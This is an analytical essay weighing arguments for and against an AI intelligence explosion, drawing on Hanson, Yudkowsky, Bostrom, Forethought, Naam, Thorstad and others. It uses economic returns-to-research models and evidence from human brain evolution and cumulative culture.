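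The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at some tasks, such as forecasting elections, where chance limits how good any forecast can be. This is plausible for elections but much less obviously true of AI research, where better methods usually produce better results. Smith also doubts that groups with tools can match a machine in every science, because members of a group can only share patterns that one person can notice and explain to another.

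### Many small insights, widely shared

Hanson's version of the argument allows for very fast change, since he has suggested that machine intelligence might bring an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. He doubts that one small team or one machine could cause this alone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), a reprint of their 2008 blog debate, opens with his imaginary company UberTool, which has identified a set of tools that help to improve one another. UberTool plans to keep its improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson accepts that tools can improve one another in bursts, but says these bursts usually run out quickly. He counts no more than three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

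The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He seems to have had the right idea decades early. But his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He says most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

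Hanson then asks more generally how far one competitor can get ahead. The leader gains more if success depends on a few crucial choices than if it depends on many small ones. The gap is smaller if rivals can copy one another or need one another's products. He thinks the winners from farming and industry were less dominant than the winners from some earlier changes, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

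Yudkowsky largely accepted this list, but added recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart's tools helped people think but didn't change the people themselves, whereas an AI that improved AI would be improving the researcher.

One team losing its funding doesn't show that no team will succeed. Hanson's argument is also weaker against an explosion that involves a whole industry, because thousands of researchers at competing AI companies, together with their many users, are the kind of large community he says progress needs. His argument mainly counts against one project getting far ahead of the others.

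### Slow contact with the world

Tom Reed makes a related argument about today's AI systems in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He grants that AI may soon automate AI research, but argues that this would not quickly produce superhuman ability in every field, because AI systems, like people, get good at things by practising them.

For most tasks, AI companies don't have the data to train on. Programmers leave behind their code, but negotiators and company founders mostly leave descriptions and advice. Training on these is a bit like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed suggests that most other tasks today are where coding would be if the internet had never existed. More efficient learning wouldn't solve the problem, because the data doesn't exist.

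Simulation doesn't solve it either, in his view, because a company can't tell whether a simulation is right without checking it against the real task. Even in coding, he notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a widely used test. Markets are harder still, Reed argues, borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, because people's preferences show up only when they choose. He thinks an isolated system would just get better at its tests. That is why his title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

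One objection is that AI researchers could invent a system that learns very quickly after release. Reed doubts that they could tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a wide range of real problems.

He calls his own claims bombastic, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible or that the world will look normal in fifty years. He exempts coding, and much of AI research consists of writing code and measuring the result, so his argument allows for an explosion within AI research itself. But the argument also makes it less likely that such an explosion would soon produce expert negotiators, drone designers or managers. He says an AI company could get around the lack of data by building its own factories and recording the workers, but that this would be slow and expensive.

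Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", by which they partly mean that its effects will arrive slowly. Useful applications take time to build, and organizations take even longer to change how they work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades. The present looks consistent with this. Smith wrote in 2026 that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Yet people still went to work as before, employment hadn't changed much, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing.

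Since both things happened at the same time, an unchanged daily life isn't good evidence that AI is improving slowly. Slow adoption delays AI's effects on people other than its developers, but it delays AI's improvement only where developers need feedback from users. In AI research, the first users are the developers themselves.

Adoption does not have to stay slow, either. In a later post on Noahpinion, Smith says that firms usually take up a technology once it becomes useful enough to be profitable. Productivity then rises very quickly where they use it, but the rise soon ends. He cites studies of electrification and of computerized machinery that found this pattern. Rapid change in one industry after another can therefore follow a long quiet period.

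### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Even if every step is small, the steps can come quickly. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) show how in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, which turns Arthur's idea into equations. Suppose that any two existing inventions have the same small chance of combining into a new one. If there are N inventions, the number of pairs grows with the square of N, and so does the rate of invention:

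dN/dt = μN²

Here μ measures how readily pairs combine. The growth is hyperbolic, even though every invention in the model is a modest combination of two earlier ones.

The result changes if old inventions go out of use. Solé and colleagues let the chance of reuse fall as a power γ of the number of newer inventions, and let each new invention combine k earlier ones. The model then produces a singularity only if k is greater than 1/(1 − γ). If inventions combine in pairs, γ must be less than one half. If the chance of reuse falls exponentially instead, there is no singularity. Growth looks hyperbolic at first, but inventors can draw only on a limited number of recent inventions, and once that pool stops growing, new inventions arrive at a constant rate.

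Solé and colleagues didn't try to fit this model to history, and the number of US patents has grown roughly exponentially, which matches neither outcome. Youn and colleagues also found that inventors have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so a shortage of combinations hasn't held them back. New technology does stay close to old technology, but we can't infer from this when a singularity would happen or how fast a takeoff would be.

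Engineers can also look ahead, which evolution can't. Every intermediate form of an animal has to survive, and Yudkowsky points out that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small useful changes leads there. Engineers can plan a machine that would be useless half finished, which removes one reason to think leaps are impossible. But they still depend on inherited parts. The inventors behind the patents in Youn's data had foresight, and they still mostly combined existing technologies.

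A company can also copy a trained AI system as often as its chips allow, whereas each person has to start learning from the beginning and takes decades to become an expert. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. Copying weakens Chollet's picture of a superhuman AI as one isolated brain, since many copies could form their own research community. It also weakens Hanson's case, because a single company might then accumulate thousands of small insights.

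But a community also needs variety, and identical copies may have the same blind spots. Clancy describes how the topics of scientific papers drifted apart when the First World War cut the two sides off from each other. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different fields. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, despite asking everyone in America who might know. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. To get a similar benefit, a company running a million copies of one system would have to give them different things to learn from.

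AI systems can also share what they learn more fully than people can. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated on an online forum with help from four masters. He thinks they lost partly because people communicate slowly. Smith suggests that AI could use cameras and sensors in factories to collect the skills, spread across many workers, that make a company like Zeiss hard to copy. If so, one system could hold knowledge that no single person has.

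Someone would still have to record the work and try out the changes in a real factory, so Reed's point about practice stands. Copies can share a lesson only after one of them has learned it. But thousands of copies can practise short tasks at the same time and pool the results, so the need for practice slows progress much less. It still slows progress where one attempt takes years, as when the only test is a patient's long-term health or a new company's survival.

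Finally, AI companies can replace a system within months, whereas human generations take decades. A new model can also learn from a record of its predecessor's work, including its mistakes. Smith notes that in about three years AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems that had defeated human mathematicians, and that people don't count this as an intelligence explosion. Small inherited steps can evidently add up to a lot quickly, but they take longer when each one has to wait for a new chip factory or for people to change how they work.

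## The case for a break with the past: AI that does AI research

The steady growth that followed past inventions may be a poor guide to AI, because those inventions did not produce new researchers. Better tools helped inventors work faster or longer, but a new researcher still took about twenty-five years to grow up and train. If an AI system can do AI research, each improvement adds to the workforce that makes the next one.

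Something similar happened once, very slowly, with human population. Forethought cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate of the world's population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. This pattern, like von Foerster's hyperbola, probably arose because more people made more discoveries, which allowed the population to grow further. Growth sped up until people began having smaller families. AI could restart this loop, with a new generation every few months instead of every few decades.

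The new workforce could also be very large. Training a leading AI system takes far more compute than running a copy of it. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the chips used to train such a system could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. But the first systems to match human experts may need a lot of compute to run. If a copy has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects the compute needed to fall soon afterwards, as the software improves.

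### From Good to Chalmers and Bostrom

Good's argument left open how much better each new machine would be than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this question in 2010 with his proportionality thesis. As Thorstad reports it, a designer that becomes more intelligent always becomes better, in the same proportion, at designing intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and eight rounds more than double the starting level. A thousandfold gain takes 73 rounds, which is about 36 years if a round lasts six months and 17 months if it lasts a week.

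Chalmers's evidence is the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. He considers it relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design things, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Both objections to the example seem right to me. The thesis could still be true, but one anecdote can't show that it would hold for seventy rounds.

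Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, put the argument as a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which intelligence improves equals "optimization power", the design effort weighted by its quality, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence I while recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as 1/I. Growth is then hyperbolic, and in his example intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow from the equation

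dI/dt = k · I · (1 + I)

Here I starts at 1, and k is set so that outside effort alone would double I in 18 months. The 1 in the brackets represents the constant outside effort, and the second I represents the machine's own contribution.

Bostrom infers from Moore's law that recalcitrance is falling. If computing capacity doubled every 18 months and the effort behind it was roughly constant, each unit of improvement must have become easier. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant. In 2014 the chip industry needed about eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep the same pace. He also denies that capacity measures intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

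Thorstad is right about the history, which removes Bostrom's main reason for expecting hyperbolic growth. Bostrom also mentions several routes to rapid improvement, such as training on much larger libraries or simplifying a computer copy of a human brain. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence.

### The economists' version

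Economists already had a model of research in which improvements get harder to find. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and recent writers have applied it to AI. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system does per unit of compute, and let L be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate or obstruct one another's work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers working at once make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the easy improvements run out. With β = 0.4, each doubling of S makes the same research effort about 24% less productive.

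While people do the research, better software doesn't add researchers. Suppose their number grows steadily and software improves at a steady rate. When research input L doubles, L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ. The growth rate stays the same only if S^β rises by the same factor, so software efficiency S must double λ/β times. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice each time research input doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past data, before any AI system does research on its own, though they disagree about its value.

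Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. The number of AI researchers that C can support rises with software efficiency, so L = C · S. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of S = c · C^λ · S^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β (r > 1), the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if r is below 1, it falls. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling time of one month.

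| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain | Gain after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66, 0.57 | 5.8 months | Formula reaches infinity at 7.7 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 months | About 4,100-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.32 | 1, 1.32, 1.74, 2.30, 3.03 | 3.9 years | About 51-fold |

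The infinity in the first row only shows that the formula must fail before that date. Any given set of chips has some best possible software, and r has to fall to zero as researchers approach it. The case for a break with the past depends on whether r stays above 1 long enough to carry AI far beyond human ability.

The earlier arguments correspond to particular values of r. Chalmers's thesis, with rounds of equal length, gives exponential growth, so r is 1. In Bostrom's reading of Moore's law, constant effort produces constant doubling times, which makes β zero and r infinite. Few economists would accept those values for any field of research. The model turns a dispute about the nature of intelligence into one about a number that people can try to measure, though it doesn't prove that there will be an explosion.

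### A large speed-up without an explosion

In the bottom row of the table, r is well below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The software still becomes about fifty times as efficient in a year. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, so this would be nearly three years of progress at that rate.

Forethought works through a similar case with r = 0.7, assuming that researchers don't get in one another's way. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought roughly compares this to the yearly improvement of today's best AI systems, which comes partly from companies buying more and better chips. In this case, software alone would match that pace, and the systems could already do AI research by themselves.

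A technical note on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, reportedly makes the same point with a higher figure. According to *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a post on an apparently AI-written blog, the note sets r at 0.7 and still gets 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with no growth in compute. I would give this second-hand figure less weight than arithmetic readers can check. The two results may differ because the first-year gain depends heavily on the initial speed of progress. In Forethought's example, if the first doubling takes two months instead of one, the gain after a year falls from about 46-fold to 14-fold.

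In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine an AI company that has fewer researchers than today's companies and much less time, but the same total compute. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge number of fast automated researchers to make much more. The comparison is a useful response to the claim that only compute matters, but it doesn't show that the speedup would be as large as the slowdown. A lab that loses nine-tenths of its staff may have nobody to run its experiments, while increasing its staff tenfold may add little because the new researchers would have to wait for chips.

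If compute keeps growing too, r still affects the speed. The AI workforce grows at the rate of compute plus the rate of software progress, and software progress is r times the growth of the workforce. Writing g for growth rates, g_S = r · (g_C + g_S), and therefore

g_S = g_C · r/(1 − r)

Software then improves as fast as compute grows if r is 0.5, and nine times as fast if r is 0.9. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* uses a fuller version of this, in which r covers only the thinking part of research and experiments need their own compute. His quick best guess is that automating AI research would make software progress 3.3 times as fast. Assuming that software accounts for half of all AI progress, overall progress would be 2.1 times as fast. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that automation speeds up progress even without an explosion.

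Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers the case where AI progress may accelerate even though compute stays fixed. Averaged over a year, progress could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast. Forethought doesn't expect it to be thirty times as fast without a completely new approach to AI.

These wide ranges are built on guesses, but they show why the size of r can't settle whether automation would be dramatic. If AI did the same research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, even though the curve kept its old shape. This would be a speed-up rather than an explosion, because each round wouldn't be faster than the last, but the difference might not matter much to people living through it.

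Hyperbolic growth would be hard to distinguish at first from a shift to faster exponential growth. Even in the second case, the growth rate would rise from its human level to its automated level as AI took over more of the work, which would look like the start of an explosion. Forethought expects the rise to end once each pass through the loop can't get any shorter. Growth might then stay exponential at a much higher rate for a while before leveling off. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would therefore be alarming, but it wouldn't prove that growth was hyperbolic.

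### Naam's objection

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that self-improvement would quickly run out. He compares designing intelligence to simulating molecules, which is still hard even though computers now offer trillions of times more calculation per dollar than in the 1950s. The work grows much faster than the number of particles, and even the fastest and least accurate approximations take about N² steps for a problem of size N. If designing intelligence is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage a gain of only 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking until intelligence levelled off at twice that of the first AI.

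His numbers follow from the rule that designing a mind of ability x takes x² units of work. The team has an ability of 1 and did 4 units to build an AI of ability 2. That AI does twice as much work in the same time, so it can do 8 units and design an AI of ability 2.83, the square root of 8. The next AI does 11.3 units and reaches 3.36. An AI of ability 4 would do 16 units, just enough to design another AI of ability 4, so progress ends there.

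Naam implicitly assumes that each AI designs its successor from scratch, with no benefit from the work that went into its own design. If designers instead build on earlier work, the units add up. The first AI then adds its 8 units to the team's 4, and its successor's ability is the square root of 12.

| | Ability if each designer starts from nothing | Ability if earlier work counts |
|---|---|---|
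| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| Fourth | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Fifth | 3.83 | 8.57 |
| Later | Never passes 4 | Rises by nearly 2 each round |

The ceiling disappears, but there is still no explosion. Doubling the ability takes four times the total work, so r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Naam's conclusion that this isn't a takeoff still holds without the ceiling. The ceiling was never very plausible, since AI developers keep their code, data and experimental results. Critics who argue that technology grows by inheritance have particular reason to reject the ceiling.

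Naam's argument now depends entirely on the N² premise, which he offers only as an analogy. In chemistry, it describes how the computation needed for a simulation grows with the size of the molecule. We have no reason to think that the work of designing a better AI follows the same rule. If that work grew as x to the power 0.8 instead, r would be 1.25 and the loop would speed up. Naam himself says a takeoff would happen if creating intelligence scaled linearly or very close to it, so he and the economists largely agree about what a takeoff would require.

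His other argument is that corporations are already superhuman intelligences. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which run better design software. This loop helped drive Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant and there was no intelligence explosion.

Intel improves its own tools, but its feedback loop depends on human engineers. A faster processor makes an engineer's simulation finish sooner, but Intel still had to hire people to get more engineers. According to figures that Thorstad cites, chipmakers increased their research effort about eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. That gives an r of roughly 5. If the engineers had been programs running on Intel's own chips, the model would predict an explosion, at least until the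 time needed to build new factories slowed it. With human engineers, it predicts steady growth for as long as companies keep hiring, which is what happened.

The Intel case therefore isn't strong evidence against an explosion, nor is it evidence for one. Transistors respond to research differently from AI software, and much of the progress in chips came from investment in factories as well as ideas.

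Naam adds that the first AI to surpass a person wouldn't come close to matching the tens of thousands of people who had built it and its hardware. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects one machine to take off overnight, but the machine's owner could run many copies. Any number of people can already run a chess program stronger than the world champion on ordinary computers at the same time. An AI researcher would be far more expensive to run at first, but each copy would become cheaper as software and chips improved.

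### Thorstad's general case

Thorstad also has objections that apply to any version of the argument. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI might approach human intelligence, but doubts that growth would then be fast enough for long enough. Many advocates imagine machines a hundred or a thousand times more intelligent than people, but he points out that a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2% a year. Because the growth they imagine would be extraordinary, he thinks they need extraordinary evidence for it.

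The obvious reply is that a slow trend among human researchers isn't the right baseline once AI takes over the research. Forethought adds that we have no good reason to expect the ceiling to be just above human level, since humans may just be the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. This makes a high ceiling plausible but doesn't show how easily AI could reach it.

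Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because of the problems themselves, not the people working on them, so replacing people with AI wouldn't help. Even a small loss of productivity, repeated over many rounds, would become a large one. The economists agree that ideas get harder to find, and β represents this effect. But the workforce also compounds, since every improvement in software makes room for more AI researchers. An explosion therefore requires the workforce to grow faster than the difficulty of research.

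Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If nine-tenths of a process took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be at most ten times as fast. For AI research, the slow tenth might be training runs or large experiments. Forethought answers that better software also reduces the compute these need. If training became thirty times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system ten times as large. Developers can also learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

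Still, some delays will remain, as Forethought accepts. I think the bottleneck argument is a strong case against a runaway explosion but not against a large speed-up, since a speed-up limited to tenfold would still allow the decade of progress per year described above.

Thorstad's physical constraints mostly concern chips. Circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them, factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits matter less to a loop that improves software on existing chips, and they don't prevent companies from making more of today's chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 80% that the chip-production loop, though slow to start, could sustain accelerating progress by itself.

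His last objection resembles Felten's observation about chess. Exponentially more computing power has also brought only linear gains in performance in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence behaves the same way, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. On the usual scale, 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in rating and exponentially in odds, and neither description is obviously the right one. Forethought notes that switching between a quantity and its logarithm doesn't change whether the curve reaches infinity, because if one grows without limit,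 so does the other. But the switch can turn an accelerating curve into a slowing one, so a claim that progress is accelerating means little without a stated measure.

The economists avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, but their model then describes an explosion in the amount of work AI can do, without any increase in its intelligence. Forethought regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on improving their own intelligence whenever that was more productive. That is a reasonable expectation, but it depends on their finding ways to do it. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and for other problems even unlimited compute might not be enough. A software loop could then reach its limit and still leave AI worse than people at some kinds of work.

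## What the evolution of the human brain shows

Humans are the only known species whose mental abilities far exceed those of their relatives, and this gap opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, while animals have existed for more than 500 million years. Since the split, the human brain has roughly quadrupled in size without changing much in its general layout, and humans have landed on the Moon. People who expect an intelligence explosion conclude that a modest improvement in a brain can bring an enormous gain in power. Sceptics answer that the gain came from culture, which took thousands of generations to build up.

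### Whether better brains kept paying off

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from the pace of human evolution. About 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain little larger than a chimpanzee's, and *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million before *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times as hard to find as the one before, the later stage should have taken far longer. He admits that three points in the fossil record can't settle this, because nobody knows how much mental progress each interval contains. But to him, brain size, tools and signs of speech all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace.

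He also considers the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking had been worth little, people with smaller brains that used less energy would have left more descendants, and brains would have shrunk. Brains grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Biologists still disagree about how it helped. *The lemur baseline*, which compares lemurs with monkeys and apes, lists three explanations for large primate brains: faster learning and better memory in general, the difficulty of finding food, and the demands of living in a group.

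Yudkowsky accepts that the growth in brain size didn't continue to the present. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, so the benefits of a bigger brain may have levelled off in very recent history. Still, the fourfold increase is evidence against the view that each small step in intelligence needs many times more hardware.

The human brain could have evolved at a steady pace despite falling returns if selection for intelligence was getting stronger, just as chipmakers kept up Moore's law only by hiring more researchers. Yudkowsky replies with a standard result from genetics. If a mutation raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction s, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. Spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance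 of spreading and takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years. One with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes ten times as long. If later improvements had been worth much less than earlier ones, evolution would have become extremely slow.

This limits how far the reproductive benefit of each mutation can have fallen, but that benefit isn't the same as the intelligence the mutation added. When people compete, someone only slightly cleverer may get most of the reproductive benefit. Yudkowsky allows for this where people chose the cleverest mates, but thinks only a convoluted reading of the record would show falling returns. The gap in his argument looks larger than he acknowledges, because he himself attributes the stronger selection to humans competing over who had the better brain.

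Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on AI helping to improve itself. Natural selection improved brains from outside, whereas an AI doing AI research would apply its own intelligence to the job. He expects such a system either to get stuck or to undergo an intelligence explosion, which might last anywhere from seconds to years. But if intelligence rose in proportion to the total amount of selection, replacing steady selection with effort proportional to intelligence would give only exponential growth, as in Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance. For the percentage growth rate to rise, intelligence would have to increase more than in proportion to selection, and Yudkowsky accepts that stronger selection could explain the slight upward bend in the record. The speed of the growth is also unknown, because we can't learn from fossils how many months of engineering equal a million years of selection.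 The hominid record therefore weakens one argument for a slow takeoff, but it doesn't show that takeoff would be fast or when it would start.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees also bears on Hanson's question of how far one competitor can get ahead. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed that modelling other minds helped people model their own, which made language possible, and that language brought politics and selection for outwitting rivals. Hanson pointed out that useful genes rarely pass between species, so chimpanzees couldn't copy an improvement in the human brain, but people copy one another's inventions all the time. Yudkowsky answered that people couldn't install an AI's better algorithms in their own heads either, and Hanson asked why other AI systems wouldn't soon have them. Both could be right, since AI might leave people behind as people left chimpanzees behind, without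 any one AI system getting far ahead of the others.

### The brain as proof that a compact learner exists

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws the more radical conclusion that a compact general learner is possible and researchers haven't found it yet. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, that starts out random and learns from experience. Even if this is wrong, he argues, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the rather small human genome, and evolution changed little of it after the split from chimpanzees. People with that one design invented farming, science and rockets.

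Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could train from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip, and that getting from the first version that seemed at all impressive to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks takeoff would be very sharp even without recursive self-improvement, because so little research would remain. He is much less definite about when this will happen, saying it is "probably 5–25 years" away.

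The brain is strong evidence that such a learner is possible, but weaker evidence about how much work it would take to build one. The genome specifies a brain that can learn, and each brain then needs years of practice and teaching. A short design can also be hard to find, as Byrnes acknowledges when he answers the objection that somebody would already have discovered it. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which may have an elegant proof that nobody has found despite a million-dollar prize. He also says nobody knows how the cortex works, which makes it hard to trust an estimate of how little research would remain after somebody found out.

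His list of human achievements raises another problem. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years but has farmed for only about the last 12,000, and rockets are far more recent. People had much the same brains before farming, so although the brain made these achievements possible, something else must explain when they happened.

### Culture as the rival explanation

Many anthropologists think the difference was cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people build up over generations by copying, correcting and combining what others made. On this view, people pulled ahead once they learned from one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate.

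Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2007 by giving the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes the battery as 16 tasks on two scales. The physical tasks include tracking a hidden reward and comparing quantities, and the social tasks include copying a solution and following someone's gaze. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children solved about three-quarters of the social ones and the apes only about a third. Children of that age already have brains roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so if bigger brains were simply better at everything, the children should have done better on both scales.

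Later research has made this result harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did about as well as apes, although their brains are less than half the size of apes' brains. Either the extra brain tissue adds little, or the tests don't measure what it adds. If the tests barely distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees don't show that the two think equally well.

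The ages weren't comparable either. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* gives the chimpanzees' average age as ten, so many were nearly grown, while the children still had most of their learning ahead of them. The social gap may also be smaller than it looked. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look towards the place where someone falsely believes an object to be, a skill researchers once considered uniquely human.

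Brains and culture may also have improved together. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species, using zoo animals kept under similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems and more cautious in exploring them. This fits the idea that species with more chances to learn from others also evolve brains that are better at learning alone. Comparing two species can't show that sociability caused the difference, but if it did, the choice between brains and culture as explanations is partly a false one.

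Other evidence comes from human societies, whose members have similar brains but different numbers of people to learn from. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of tools that ten island societies in Oceania used to gather food from the sea. Larger societies generally had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71, so a population 250 times as large had only about five times as many kinds. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people and 19 kinds, fewer than Tikopia had with 1,500 people. The exact relationship is uncertain because there were only ten societies, one of them much larger than the rest.

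Tasmania is the best-known case of a society that seems to have lost technology. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 8,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record, although their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a small, isolated population gradually loses difficult skills, because learners copy imperfectly and have few outstanding experts to copy. Dwight Read and other critics reply that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment and that giving up fish may have made sense. They also point out that environmental conditions predict the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population does. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for any general claim, and the Oceania figures are better.

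If culture made the difference, AI may not be able to repeat the human leap. A species would learn to accumulate knowledge only once, and AI systems built on human knowledge would already be past that threshold. Yudkowsky sets out this argument and gives several replies. One is that people may be only just past the threshold, since they share knowledge slowly and incompletely through speech. Another is that printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, even though it came long after language. He also doubts that chimpanzees with perfectly linked brains would understand linear algebra even in a million years. But he concedes that records of past growth can't easily confirm or refute a one-time threshold.

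The printing press suggests that the gains from sharing knowledge didn't end with language. But it supports the cultural account as much as Yudkowsky's, because printing changed how people shared ideas without changing their brains. If the cultural account is right, the speed of a takeoff depends less on how clever one AI system is than on how fast many systems can learn new things and pass them on.

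### How much searching evolution did

Some arguments about when the singularity will happen also draw on evolution. If blind trial and error found human intelligence, repeating the search on a computer should find it too, and the compute required would be an upper bound on what AI needs. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated this amount in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They counted only the period since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, because engineers can skip earlier inventions such as the chemistry of cells.

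The world has about 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, or 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover other animals. They estimated that simulating a billion years of these brains in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, depending on how much detail each neuron requires. (Their figures for one neuron, from about 1 to 10^10 calculations per second, actually put the lower end at 10^34.) The fastest computer at the time did 10^16. One a million times faster would still fall short of 10^31 by a factor of a billion.

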